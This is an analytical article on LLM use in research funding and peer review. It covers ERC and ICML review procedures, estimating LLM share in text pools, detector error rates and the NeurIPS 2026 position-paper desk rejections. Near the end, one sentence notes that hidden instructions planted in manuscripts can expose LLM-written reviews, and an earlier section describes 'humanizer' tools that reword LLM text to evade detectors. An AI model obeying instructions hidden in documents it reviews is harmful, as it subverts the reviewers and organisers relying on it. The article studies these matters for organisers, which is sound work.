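# How LLM-assisted writing is changing research funding and peer review

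## How grants and papers are reviewed, and where LLMs enter

In peer review, researchers judge the work of other researchers. Funders use it to choose projects, and journals and conferences use it to choose papers. Reviewers mostly judge a written document, and writing a clear, well-organised one used to take a lot of time and skill. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now correct, rewrite or draft a research text in minutes. They can also read one and produce a review of it.

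Review procedures vary between countries and fields. A European grant application and a machine-learning conference paper together go through most of the stages that an organiser (the funder, journal or conference running the review) has to manage.

### A grant application, from call to panel decision

The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research with European Union money. Its Starting Grants normally pay up to €1.5 million over five years to researchers who finished their PhD within the past ten years. According to the ERC's *Information for Applicants to the Starting and Consolidator Grant Calls* (2026), the 2027 call closed on 14 October 2026. Applicants submit a two-part scientific proposal together with a CV and track record, a budget, and a letter of support from the proposed host institution. Staff check that the application is complete and the applicant is eligible, and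 they use software to check all proposals for similar ones from different applicants.

Each proposal then goes to one of 28 panels, normally the one the applicant chose. A panel has a chair and 11 to 17 members, according to the ERC's *Guide for Peer Reviewers* (2022). The members read as generalists, since a single panel covers, for example, all of computer science. At the first step they see only the five-page Part I of the proposal, the CV and the track record. In *Changes to the ERC evaluation procedures* (2025), the ERC's president, Maria Leptin, cut the number of readers per proposal from four to three, the legal minimum, with extra readers for complex or interdisciplinary cases. One reviewer told Science|Business that they had around 20 to 25 proposals to sort at this stage and maybe eight to read in greater depth later.

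The panel then meets for a week. In an April letter to researchers, the ERC (2026) wrote that this system had worked efficiently with 50 to 150 proposals per panel. The 2027 call drew 7,710 applications, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). That averages about 275 per panel, which would leave under nine minutes for each in a 40-hour week. Panels can save some time by not discussing proposals that every reader marked low. Leptin expected a cut-off of 3.5 out of 5 to remove about 30% of the discussions; in the 2027 call, each panel sets its own cut-off.

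Each panel can send at most 44 proposals to the second step, so the 28 panels can advance at most 1,232 in total. They will therefore reject at least five in six of the 2027 applicants based on only five pages and a CV.

The ERC wants those five pages to show whether the idea is worth pursuing, and it leaves methodological details to Part II. In 2025, some panel members objected to this split because they thought anybody could name an important problem but far fewer people could solve one. Leptin replied that really good ideas are hard to come by, and that the idea is often a way of solving a known problem. The panel members' worry probably deserves more weight now, because an LLM can quickly write a plausible five-page case for an important problem.

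At the second step, the panel reads the whole file, and usually two to five remote referees who know the subject closely also assess the proposal. Each referee typically assesses one to three proposals. The applicant also presents the project and answers questions in a video interview of about 30 minutes. The interview is the first test of whether the applicant can explain and defend the project without the text. The ERC's *Timeframe Starting Grant 2027 evaluation* schedules the interviews for late May to mid-June 2027 and the results for August, ten months after the deadline.

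Panel members work under contract. The European Commission's *Contracts* page for outside experts lists a general rate of €450 a day plus travel and allowances, with separate terms for reading at home. Remote referees, who know most about the subject, are unpaid.

American practice differs in its details, but few people read applications closely there either. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told applicants in an older guidance page, *First-Level Peer Review*, that panels usually discuss an application for 10 to 15 minutes and that probably only two people read it carefully. According to the University of Arizona's guidance for its researchers, reviewers' preliminary scores often determine which applications the panel discusses.

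A call's success rate, the number of awards divided by the number of applications, is the usual measure of how hard it is to win. For the 2026 Starting Grants it was 8.8%, from 4,807 proposals, according to UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition*. For 2027, Daily Baltic reports 373 planned grants, which works out at 4.8%. The rate also depends on the budget and on who may apply, so a fall does not mean that proposals have got worse. The 2027 call had less money and wider eligibility than the one before.

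Success rates also depend on which applications are counted. The ERC's first call, in 2007, drew 9,167 applications, sent 8,787 of them to peer review, and awarded 299 grants. Leptin gives the success rate as 3.4%, which counts only reviewed applications. The rate for all applications is 3.3%.

### A paper, from submission to acceptance

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which take submissions by a fixed deadline and decide on all of them together. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), authors upload manuscripts without their names. The chairs desk-reject some of these, for example for breaking the rules on length or anonymity. Desk rejection means that editors, chairs or staff reject a submission before any outside reviewer sees it. Each remaining paper goes to several reviewers, who have a few weeks to read a handful of papers alongside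 their ordinary jobs. The authors answer the reviews in writing, the reviewers may change their scores, and an area chair (a more senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers) recommends a decision.

ICML's reviewers are unpaid, so the conference relies largely on reciprocal reviewing, which requires people who submit papers to review other people's. According to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by programme chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, authors must nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper, and anyone who submits four or more papers must take on a reviewing or organising role. Reviewers who neglect the job may have all their own submissions desk-rejected. As a small incentive, the top quarter of reviewers get free registration.

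Journals have no common deadline. An editor reads each manuscript first, and at selective journals desk rejection is the most common outcome. The rest usually go to two or three unpaid reviewers, who may take weeks or months. Many papers then go through one or more rounds of revision.

ICML uses double-blind review, in which reviewers aren't told who wrote a paper and authors aren't told who reviewed it. Many journals hide only the reviewers' names. Double-blind review doesn't always keep authors anonymous, because they often post their manuscript as a preprint, a public version on a server that does little or no quality checking, and a reviewer who searches for the title will find their names. A rejected paper can also keep circulating and collecting citations as a preprint without ever passing review.

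Grant reviewers and paper reviewers can check different things besides the text. A grant panel knows who the applicant is, can look up earlier publications and can eventually ask questions, but the research has not been done yet. A paper reviewer has finished work to examine, and can follow a proof, open the cited papers and sometimes inspect the code or data. However, paper reviewers seldom have time to rerun an experiment, and under double-blind rules they should not consider the author's record. Both kinds of reviewer rely on the prose most at the first reading, when they also have the least time.

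### Degrees of LLM assistance

LLM-assisted writing is any use of an LLM on a text, from fixing commas to producing the entire document. Agents, at the far end of this range, are LLM systems that carry out a long task largely by themselves: searching the literature, writing and running code, and writing up the result.

| Use | What the LLM supplies | What the person supplies | Share of sentences from the LLM |
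|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Small repairs | Ideas, evidence and nearly all the wording | Low |
| Translating or rewriting a finished draft | Most of the wording | Ideas, evidence and structure | High |
| Drafting from notes | Wording, structure and some of the argument | Results, notes and (one hopes) checking | High |
| Suggesting a question or study design | Part of the idea | The choice among suggestions, and all the wording | Near zero |
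| Producing a whole paper with an agent | Question, analysis and text | A topic, perhaps a final check | Near total |

The phrase "AI-written" covers very different uses of LLMs. It can mean that a biologist had an LLM translate a Portuguese draft into English, or that an agent produced a study from start to finish. The share of LLM sentences could be similar in both, but the biologist ran the experiment and can answer for it, while no person may ever have checked the agent's study. The phrase also leaves out the researcher who takes an idea from an LLM and writes it up by hand, which might be the case that matters most to a funder that pays for originality.

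Organisers already distinguish between kinds of LLM-assisted writing. Agarwal and colleagues list low-quality AI-generated submissions among the abuses that can lead to desk rejection, and in the same announcement describe plans to offer authors an LLM that comments on their drafts. The ERC lets applicants use help from AI or from other people, such as paid grant writers, and holds them fully responsible for the text either way.

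Actual use varies widely too. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) describes a study in which Yifan Qian and colleagues scored grant proposals from two large US universities by how much LLM assistance the text showed. Use rose sharply in early 2023, but a large share of the proposals showed little or none.

### Who uses LLMs, and what they gain

Applicants now use LLMs on proposals, and authors use them on papers. Reviewers can use them to summarise a submission, look for errors or write the review. ICML permits fairly broad use by reviewers where the authors consent, while the ERC forbids any use of generative AI in evaluating proposals. Review organisers are also starting to consider LLMs. UKRI, the main public research funder in the United Kingdom, announced in September 2026 that it would run an AI system over past applications and compare its conclusions with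 the decisions of reviewers and panels.

The most obvious gain is time. Leptin told reporters that language models help applicants write and format proposals much faster. If an ERC application takes its author four weeks, the roughly 7,300 applications that will fail in the 2027 Starting Grant call will take early-career researchers more than 560 years of work in total. Some of that work is useful thinking that the author would have had to do anyway, but a lot of it is formatting, trimming to length and rearranging text to fit a template, which a machine can do without leaving anyone worse off. Reviewers could also save time, since a clear proposal is quicker to read than a muddled one and an LLM can tidy rough notes into a usable review.

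Fairness is at least as good an argument. Most leading journals and conferences use English, as do many international funding calls. Researchers who write in a second language may spend extra hours on the text, pay for editing, or irritate reviewers who mistake awkward sentences for muddled thinking, regardless of how good the research is. Well-funded universities have long eased the problem with grant offices and professional editors, and an LLM gives researchers who have neither something similar at little or no cost. If reviewers have been marking good science down for its English, LLM editing makes their judgements more accurate. The gains in output do seem to be largest among authors whose first language is very different from English.

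Cheaper writing also makes it easier to submit more, and the hours that authors save can come back as reading for unpaid reviewers.

### What an organiser has to decide

UKRI responded with eight measures at once, starting in October 2026. They include limiting demand for popular calls, interviews for higher-risk awards, and more distributed peer review, in which the applicants to a call review one another's proposals. UKRI is also testing triage by its own staff, a first sorting that decides which applications get full review. Most organisers will find it easier to take the decisions in sequence, because the earlier answers constrain the later ones:

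1. Whether to measure LLM use at all, and whether to act on a result for a single document or only for the whole pool of submissions.
2. How much credit a paper should get for being well written.
3. How much credit a proposal should get for it, given that there are no results yet to set against the prose.
4. How many submissions the available reviewers can handle, and how to limit the number if there are too many.
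5. What authors and applicants may do with an LLM, and what they have to disclose.
6. What reviewers may do with one, given that submissions are usually confidential.
7. Whether the organiser should itself use AI to screen, score or comment on submissions.
8. Which evidence other than prose to ask for, such as an interview, working code or a record of past work, and at what stage.
9. What to do in a small field such as AI safety, where there may not be enough qualified reviewers, or enough grantmakers (the people who investigate applications and recommend or make grants, usually at private funders), to carry out the procedures that larger fields rely on.

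## Detecting LLM text in a pool and in a single document

An organiser may want to know what share of this year's submissions LLMs wrote, or whether an LLM wrote a particular paper. Estimating the share is much easier because, across thousands of texts, human writing that resembles an LLM's and LLM writing that resembles a person's roughly cancel out. Errors can't cancel out in a judgement about a single paper, so a mistake can lead to an author's work being wrongly desk-rejected.

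### Estimating the share across many texts

LLMs use some words far more often than people do. After ChatGPT came out, for example, the probability that a sentence in a peer review for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, contained the word "meticulous" rose about 35-fold. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, turned this habit into a measurement. Their method estimates how far the vocabulary of a pool has moved from human usage towards an LLM's. The result is the estimated LLM share, α: the fraction of sentences in a body of texts that an LLM wrote or rewrote. It works as follows:

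1. Collect texts of the same kind from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote themselves.
2. Have an LLM produce a matching set. Liang and colleagues gave it papers and asked for fresh reviews. In later studies of abstracts, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, and Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, had an LLM rewrite the same human texts. Rewriting is the cleaner design, since the content stays the same and the differences in vocabulary come from the LLM's style.
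3. For each word on a list, work out the share of sentences that contain it in the human set and in the LLM set. Liang and colleagues used only adjectives, without technical terms, because adjectives gave the steadiest results.
4. For each sentence x in the new pool, use those shares to calculate two probabilities: P(x), the probability of that combination of words if a person wrote the sentence, and Q(x), the probability if an LLM did.
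5. Treat the pool as a mixture, (1 − α) · P + α · Q, and choose the α that makes the observed sentences most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

Written out, the last step picks the α that maximises this sum over all the sentences in the pool:

Σ log[(1 − α) · P(x) + α · Q(x)]

With a single word, the calculation fits on one line. Suppose the word occurs in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 20 of every 1,000 LLM sentences and 4 of every 1,000 sentences in the new pool. The most likely α is the one at which the mixture predicts exactly what the organiser observed:

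4 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 20, so α = 3/19, or about 16%.

A pool of 10,000 sentences would contain the word about 40 times. Chance alone could easily make that 28 or 52, which would put α anywhere from about 9% to 22%. Using every adjective instead of one narrows the range greatly. But a ten-sentence abstract has few adjectives and probably won't contain the word. Qian and colleagues calculate an α for each grant abstract, which is reasonable when they compare large groups of grants but would be a poor basis for accusing one applicant.

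Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures they had made themselves, so they knew the right answer. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points for reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, and within 2.4 for a robotics conference. Classifying the texts one by one and adding up the results did much worse, with errors of at least 6.2 points even on familiar material. The method also returned 1.6% for ICLR reviews that predate ChatGPT, so an α of 2% cannot be distinguished from zero. For the following year's ICLR reviews it returned 10.6%, well above the error.

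### What α leaves out

Liang and colleagues designed the method to ignore light help, and it mostly does. When they had ChatGPT correct only the spelling and grammar of human reviews, α barely changed. When they reduced human reviews to bullet points and had an LLM expand them again, α rose about as much as if the LLM had written the reviews from scratch. α therefore doesn't measure whether the people involved had ideas of their own. It can be low even when the ideas came from an LLM, because a researcher who takes a study design from an LLM and writes it up by hand adds nothing to the estimate.

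Text that an LLM drafted and an author then heavily edited will mostly go undetected too, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. Like many of these studies, theirs also covers only abstracts, and authors may well use LLMs differently in the rest of the paper. α also doesn't show how LLM use is spread across a pool. An α of 16% could mean that one author in six had an LLM write the whole text, or that every author had it write one sentence in six, and an organiser would probably want to treat these two pools differently.

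The estimate also depends on reference texts that go out of date. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) found that many words thought to indicate LLM use were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, particularly over the past decade. If people in the one-word example had come to use the word in 2 of 1,000 sentences without LLMs, the correct α would be 2/18, or 11%. The words LLMs use unusually often also change as companies release new models, according to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026). If authors had switched to an LLM that uses the word in only 10 of 1,000 sentences, the correct α would be 3/9, or 33%.

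An organiser can and should rebuild the LLM reference set each year with current models. Qian and colleagues built theirs with GPT-3.5, which was already old when applicants wrote many of the grants in their data. The human reference set is harder to update, because nobody can now collect a large body of new research prose and be sure that it was written without an LLM.

One alternative needs no LLM reference set. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for words that had suddenly become more common than earlier years would predict. From this excess, they estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 involved LLM use. Some changes are large enough to see without statistics. Kousha (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*,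 found that the share of open-access biomedical papers using "underscore" six or more times grew more than a hundredfold between 2022 and 2025. Neither method can show that a particular paper used an LLM, because some people have always favored words like "underscore".

### How a detector scores one document

*Ability of AI detection tools and humans* reports a test in which raters sorted texts by how much AI had contributed and were right 19% of the time. Of 30 texts that people had written unaided, the raters called 13 AI-written and another 12 a mixture of human and AI writing. Reviewers nonetheless often believe that they can recognise LLM prose.

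AI-text detectors do far better. A detector is a classifier that estimates the probability that a passage is LLM-written, and the best ones are trained on large collections of human and LLM text. Pangram, a commercial detector that has done well in recent tests, splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It gives each window a probability and flags those above 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% means that every window looked LLM-written overall, but each one may still contain sentences that a person wrote.

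A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags, and its sensitivity is the share of LLM-written texts it catches. Raising the threshold for a flag lowers both, so an organiser has to choose between fewer false accusations and catching more LLM text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest starting with a policy cap, which is the highest false-positive rate the organiser will accept. The organiser chooses the cap before looking at anyone's score, sets the threshold to stay under it, and then checks how much LLM text the detector still catches.

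### Error rates on human and LLM text

Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and on LLM imitations of them. Pangram made almost no errors on either kind of text, and it was the only detector that could keep false positives under 0.5% and still catch nearly all the LLM text. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre. The claim that AI detectors don't work was fair for tools like that one, but it is out of date for the best current ones. However, the study did not test academic prose, only news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés.

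Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the detectors available in June 2026 on text that included scientific writing. Neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero flagged any of 495 human passages, and both caught nearly everything that LLMs wrote from a simple prompt. Epoch AI then gave the LLMs five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations overall and 25% of the scientific ones, including almost half of those by Google's Gemini. Anyone could produce such imitations by pasting a few old papers into a prompt.

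A larger test in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also found a low false-positive rate. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period when almost no LLM text should have existed. It caught 71% of LLM text in languages other than English, so organisers of non-English calls can expect it to miss more.

These figures also go out of date quickly. When Pangram released version 3.3, it admitted that the previous version had marked some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Developers have to keep updating their detectors for new models, so an organiser whose deadline falls just after a new model's release may get worse results than published tests suggest.

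### Edited text

Most of the difficult cases are texts to which both a person and an LLM contributed. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had an LLM produce three new versions of each. They then ran everything through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to get it past detectors. For the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which predate LLM writing tools, the detectors flagged these shares:

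| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| LLM rewrites the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| LLM rewrites it with the full article at hand | 80% | 45% |
| LLM writes a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |
| Any of the LLM versions after the humanizer | 2% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. They are right about evasion in their own test, where the humanizer evaded Pangram, although a different one had failed to do so in Jabarian and Imas's test a year earlier. Their claim about honest editing needs qualifying because the prompts asked the LLM to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond fixing grammar. An LLM wrote most of that wording, so the flags were arguably correct. They become false accusations only if the organiser's rule allows this kind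 of rewriting, as many rules do.

Pangram also flagged 15% of the untouched abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Theologians may use LLMs more than chemists, or the detector may make more mistakes on wordy prose. Nobody knows how the authors wrote these abstracts, so the test can't show which explanation is right.

Some detectors also return a "mixed" verdict for documents that contain both human and LLM text. Organisers should be careful about counting this verdict as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that, on admissions essays from before ChatGPT, GPTZero and Pangram had very low false-positive rates when only the "AI" label counted as AI, and much higher rates when "mixed" did too.

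### Second-language writers

An early worry about detectors was that they would be unfair to people writing in a second language, because simple sentences and a small vocabulary can look like machine text. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, using the records of an English editing company that employs one of the three researchers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing raised one popular detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) found that errors by three detectors, including GPTZero, fell more heavily on non-native authors and on certain disciplines.

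Neither study included Pangram, but the company reports a low false-positive rate of 0.02% on longer texts in second-language English. For academic writing, Pangram's model card for version 3.1 gives 0.03% for English originals and 0.17% for machine-translated texts, though the second figure probably represents a single error in only 600 texts. I would give these numbers some weight because outside tests have broadly confirmed the company's other claims, but an organiser with many second-language authors should ask for an independent test before rejecting anybody.

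*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the model card for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations and reference lists outside the detector's scope, and warns of errors when software extracts text from a PDF. So a biologist who has an LLM translate a Portuguese draft should expect a high score that means very little. Before scoring anything, an organiser should at least remove the references and check that the extracted text is readable.

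### Why the same detector can be right in one pool and wrong in another

Suppose an organiser runs a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 papers. How far to trust a flag depends on how many of the papers LLMs wrote:

| | LLMs wrote 20% | LLMs wrote 2% |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-written papers | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags (95% of these) | 190 | 19 |
| Human-written papers | 800 | 980 |
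| Wrong flags (1% of these) | 8 | 9.8 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 8/198 = 4% | 9.8/28.8 = 34% |

Almost the same number of people are wrongly accused in both columns, but they make up a third of everyone accused when few papers in the pool are LLM-written. An estimate of α can help an organiser guess which column is closer to their own pool, although α is based on sentences and the table on papers.

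Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the share of wrong flags in the second column to about 5%. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. Epoch AI found no false positives among 165 scientific passages, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, at which nearly half the flags in the second column would be wrong. Larger tests suggest that Pangram's real rate is far lower on ordinary English prose. An organiser with an unusual pool can check the rate by running the detector on a few thousand of its own submissions from before 2022. This is inexpensive and can't harm anybody.

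### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. For 2026 the track had a different AI policy from the main conference. Its chairs required authors to write the final paper substantially themselves. Authors could use AI in the research, but in the text only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". They had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

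In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026), the chairs reasoned that LLM text is often slick but can drift from what the authors meant, and that reviewers then have to do the checking. They also thought that LLM drafting brings the research community little benefit when the whole contribution is an argument.

The chairs ran Pangram on all 969 submissions, and 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. This surprised them, so before acting they investigated further, first by scoring papers from comparable venues. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, publishes papers of a similar style, and none of its 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, scored 50% or higher. The share of papers scoring 100% was 8.2% in the 2025 position-paper track and 2.1% in NeurIPS's 2026 track for datasets and evaluations.

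The chairs then worried that a short LLM passage might cause a large window to be flagged. They switched to windows of about 100 words, which cut the share of submissions scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. The smaller windows also missed more LLM text. When the chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers, all ten scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven reached 90% with the smaller ones.

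Finally, they took a passage of about 100 words from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 work on it in twelve ways, from proofreading to writing an original passage. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading or light copy-editing, but flagged the uses that clearly broke the rule. It never flagged a passage when the LLM wrote only the last 20% or less.

The chairs then combined the scores with other information about the authors:

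| Decision | Pangram score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Desk rejection | 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, or had another desk rejection | 79 |
| Desk rejection | 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 |
| Request for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

That makes 178 desk rejections, or 18.4% of submissions, which authors could not normally appeal. The other 123 papers, 12.7%, faced rejection unless their authors sent evidence by 15 June 2026. The authors had to link to a version history and identify a draft from before the AI edits, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work afterwards. The chairs said they might accept equivalent evidence if it was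 well justified. They published their account before the deadline, so it doesn't include how many of the 123 papers were rejected.

Critics objected that nobody knew the detector's error rates on this particular pool. They were right, and the same would be true of any live call, since measuring the rates would require knowing how each of the 969 papers was written. In their post, the chairs respond by citing the comparison tests, the cautious thresholds and audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. They also argue that the burden of proof should fall on authors who want to use AI heavily, who should keep records. Those who use it heavily but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the rule, and the chairs think it wrong to burden the whole community with telling them apart.

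I think the chairs have good reason to trust the detector on papers that people wrote entirely by themselves. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about one paper even if no author in the pool had used an LLM. The pool also clearly contained a lot of LLM text, so it is closer to the first column of the base-rate table than to the second.

The case is weaker for authors who had an LLM edit their work. The rule allowed copy-editing, but the evidence that Pangram does not flag copy-edited text came from only ten passages. None were flagged, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Karr and colleagues found rates of 64% to 80% for rewritten abstracts, although they used an earlier version of Pangram, a lower threshold and prompts that asked for more than copy-editing. The chairs listed heavy copy-editing and translation as borderline. An author who wrote a paper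 in Chinese and had an LLM translate it could plausibly have scored over 90%. That author would have had no ordinary way to appeal, while an author who scored 85% could send in drafts.

It would have been better to offer all 301 authors or teams the chance to provide evidence. The chairs would have had up to 178 more files to read, but probably far fewer, because authors without earlier drafts would have had little reason to reply.

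### Fabricated references and other harder evidence

The author and the organiser can both check a reference, but neither can check a detector's score by looking at the paper. LLMs sometimes cite works that do not exist, with plausible authors, a plausible title and a real journal. An editor can check a citation by searching for the title, following the DOI (the permanent identifier that most journals give an article) and looking at the contents page of the cited volume. If the work exists, the author can send a copy within minutes.

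Software can make the first pass through a long reference list, but a person should check every reference it flags. *AI for scientific integrity*, a review of detectors and automated checks for errors, including citation errors, concluded that these tools were not yet reliable enough for academic assessment. A search for a real work can also fail because authors misspell titles or copy wrong years, preprints change their titles before publication, and databases miss many books and older papers in other languages. Several references to works that don't exist are very hard to explain without an LLM, whereas a garbled reference to a real work is ordinary carelessness.

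A fabricated reference proves that the author cited a work without having read it, but not that an LLM wrote the paper. The author may have written every sentence and asked a chatbot only for the bibliography, or copied the reference from another paper. Citing an unread work is a fault whatever the organiser's rule on AI, so the organiser can act on it without establishing who wrote the prose. Because a person has confirmed each case, there should be very few false positives, and the base rate hardly matters.

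The drawback of checking for fabricated references is low sensitivity. An LLM that can search the literature will mostly cite real papers, and a careful author can check a bibliography in an hour or two. A clean reference list is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text. LLMs can also cite a real paper for something it does not contain, and detecting that requires reading the paper.

A few other traces are similarly easy to verify. Authors sometimes leave a chatbot's own words in the manuscript, such as "Here is the paragraph you requested", which shows that nobody read the passage before submitting it. Hidden instructions in a manuscript can expose reviews that an LLM wrote. Authors may also be unable to explain their own papers. When an editor of a machine-learning journal questioned authors in August 2026, those of three papers could not answer basic questions about their work,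 the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026).

For most organisers, the sensible use of a detector is to decide which papers deserve this kind of check. Scoring a whole pool takes little staff time, and an editor can then check the references of the highest-scoring papers and ask the authors for drafts where something looks wrong. Karr and colleagues recommend much the same, treating the score as one input alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. If a high score were the only evidence, the editor would ask the author about it and, given a reasonable answer, send the paper to ordinary review.

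## Judging what polished prose says about a paper

Reviewers have to decide how much good writing should count in a paper's favour. It used to be some evidence of quality, because a clear paper took many hours of revision and an understanding of the work. It is hard to explain why an experiment settles a question without knowing whether it does. Economists call this a costly signal, which carries information as long as it takes weak candidates more effort to produce than strong ones. Prose was always a noisy signal, because some excellent researchers write badly and a well-funded laboratory can pay an editor. LLMs make it much noisier by reducing the effort for everyone, and probably most for authors who would have struggled to explain their work unaided.

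### How cheap polish changes the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should learn from polish. Suppose that half of all papers are strong, and that 80% of the strong papers and 30% of the weak ones are polished. The chance that a polished paper is strong is then:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 73%

The reader started at 50%, so polish was worth noticing. The table compares this case with two others that could arise once LLMs are common. All the polish rates are invented.

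| | Strong papers that are polished | Weak papers that are polished | Chance that a polished paper is strong | Chance that an unpolished paper is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing is costly | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Nearly everyone uses an LLM | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Weak authors lean on it more | 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |

When nearly everyone uses an LLM, polished prose is almost no evidence that a paper is strong. If weak authors use LLMs more than strong authors do, polish is slight evidence that the paper is weak. At a selective journal where only 20% of submissions are strong, the chance that a polished paper is strong also falls, from 40% to 21% in the first case and 18% in the second.

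An editor who still desk-rejects every unpolished paper can therefore end up rejecting mostly strong ones. Out of 1,000 papers, the editor would once have rejected 450, of which 100 were strong. If weak authors use LLMs more than strong authors do, the editor would reject only 150, of which 100 would still be strong.

### How much readers reward good writing

In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) tested whether polish sways reviewers by having 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand edited without changing the research. Two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper. Thirty economists then each judged five original and five edited papers, without knowing about the editing or seeing two versions of the same paper. They rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations better and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference.

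The median economist spent only four and a half minutes on each paper, so the result applies best to quick decisions such as desk rejection. Bichler and Gopal (2026) point out in *Certification under Cheap Generation* that editing can make a contribution easier to assess. The economists may have given higher marks because they could now follow the research, which is a good reason to do so. The editors were trying to make the papers easier to follow when they reorganised introductions, cut unnecessary words and preferred "use" to "utilize".

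In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) found that LLM-modified text used longer, more complex words and a less varied vocabulary. In their pilot study, 20 experts in language processing still rated LLM-improved passages as more understandable and exciting overall, even though they expressed negative attitudes towards LLMs.

AI reviewers are sensitive to tone too. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six LLMs scored 504 ICLR papers alongside rewrites that sounded either more or less confident. All six scored the less confident versions below the originals. Two scored the more confident versions above the originals, two scored them below, and two showed no significant difference.

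### Output after authors adopt LLMs

The largest study of authors who adopt LLMs is by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025). They collected about 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024: 1.2 million from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

The researchers estimated α for each abstract and counted an author as an LLM user from their first preprint after ChatGPT's release with an α above 10%. They then compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the change among authors whose abstracts never crossed that threshold. They gave each of these non-adopters a random date for the comparison. The analysis covers only authors who had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021. It leaves out core AI fields, where output was already growing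 fast, and the month of adoption, when every adopter had by definition posted a preprint.

| Repository | Gain in output | Extra preprints per author per year | Gain if adoption requires an α above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 0.83 | 20.1% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 0.66 | 15.8% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 0.55 | 42.5% |

The third column comes from a separate, simpler model. Kusumegi and colleagues think the gains in the last column are smaller because a strict threshold leaves many real users in the comparison group.

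A more serious problem is that the method detects adoption only when somebody posts a preprint. A researcher who stopped posting in 2023 could never count as an adopter, so the comparison group includes people who were slowing down for unrelated reasons. This probably exaggerates the gain. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that productivity may affect when someone adopts an LLM. An organiser can reasonably expect LLM users to submit more, but the evidence is too weak to support planning around a particular percentage.

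### The case for LLMs as a leveller

The gains varied with authors' backgrounds, from 23.7% for authors on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for authors on bioRxiv with Asian names at Asian institutions. Names and addresses are a crude guide to first language, so some authors will have been put in the wrong group. Because this mixes the groups, the true difference between first- and second-language writers may be larger.

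This is good evidence that LLMs remove a burden that used to fall more heavily on some researchers than others. The experiment by Feld and colleagues suggests how much that burden mattered. Only four of the 22 students who supplied papers were native English speakers, and editing helped the poorly written papers most.

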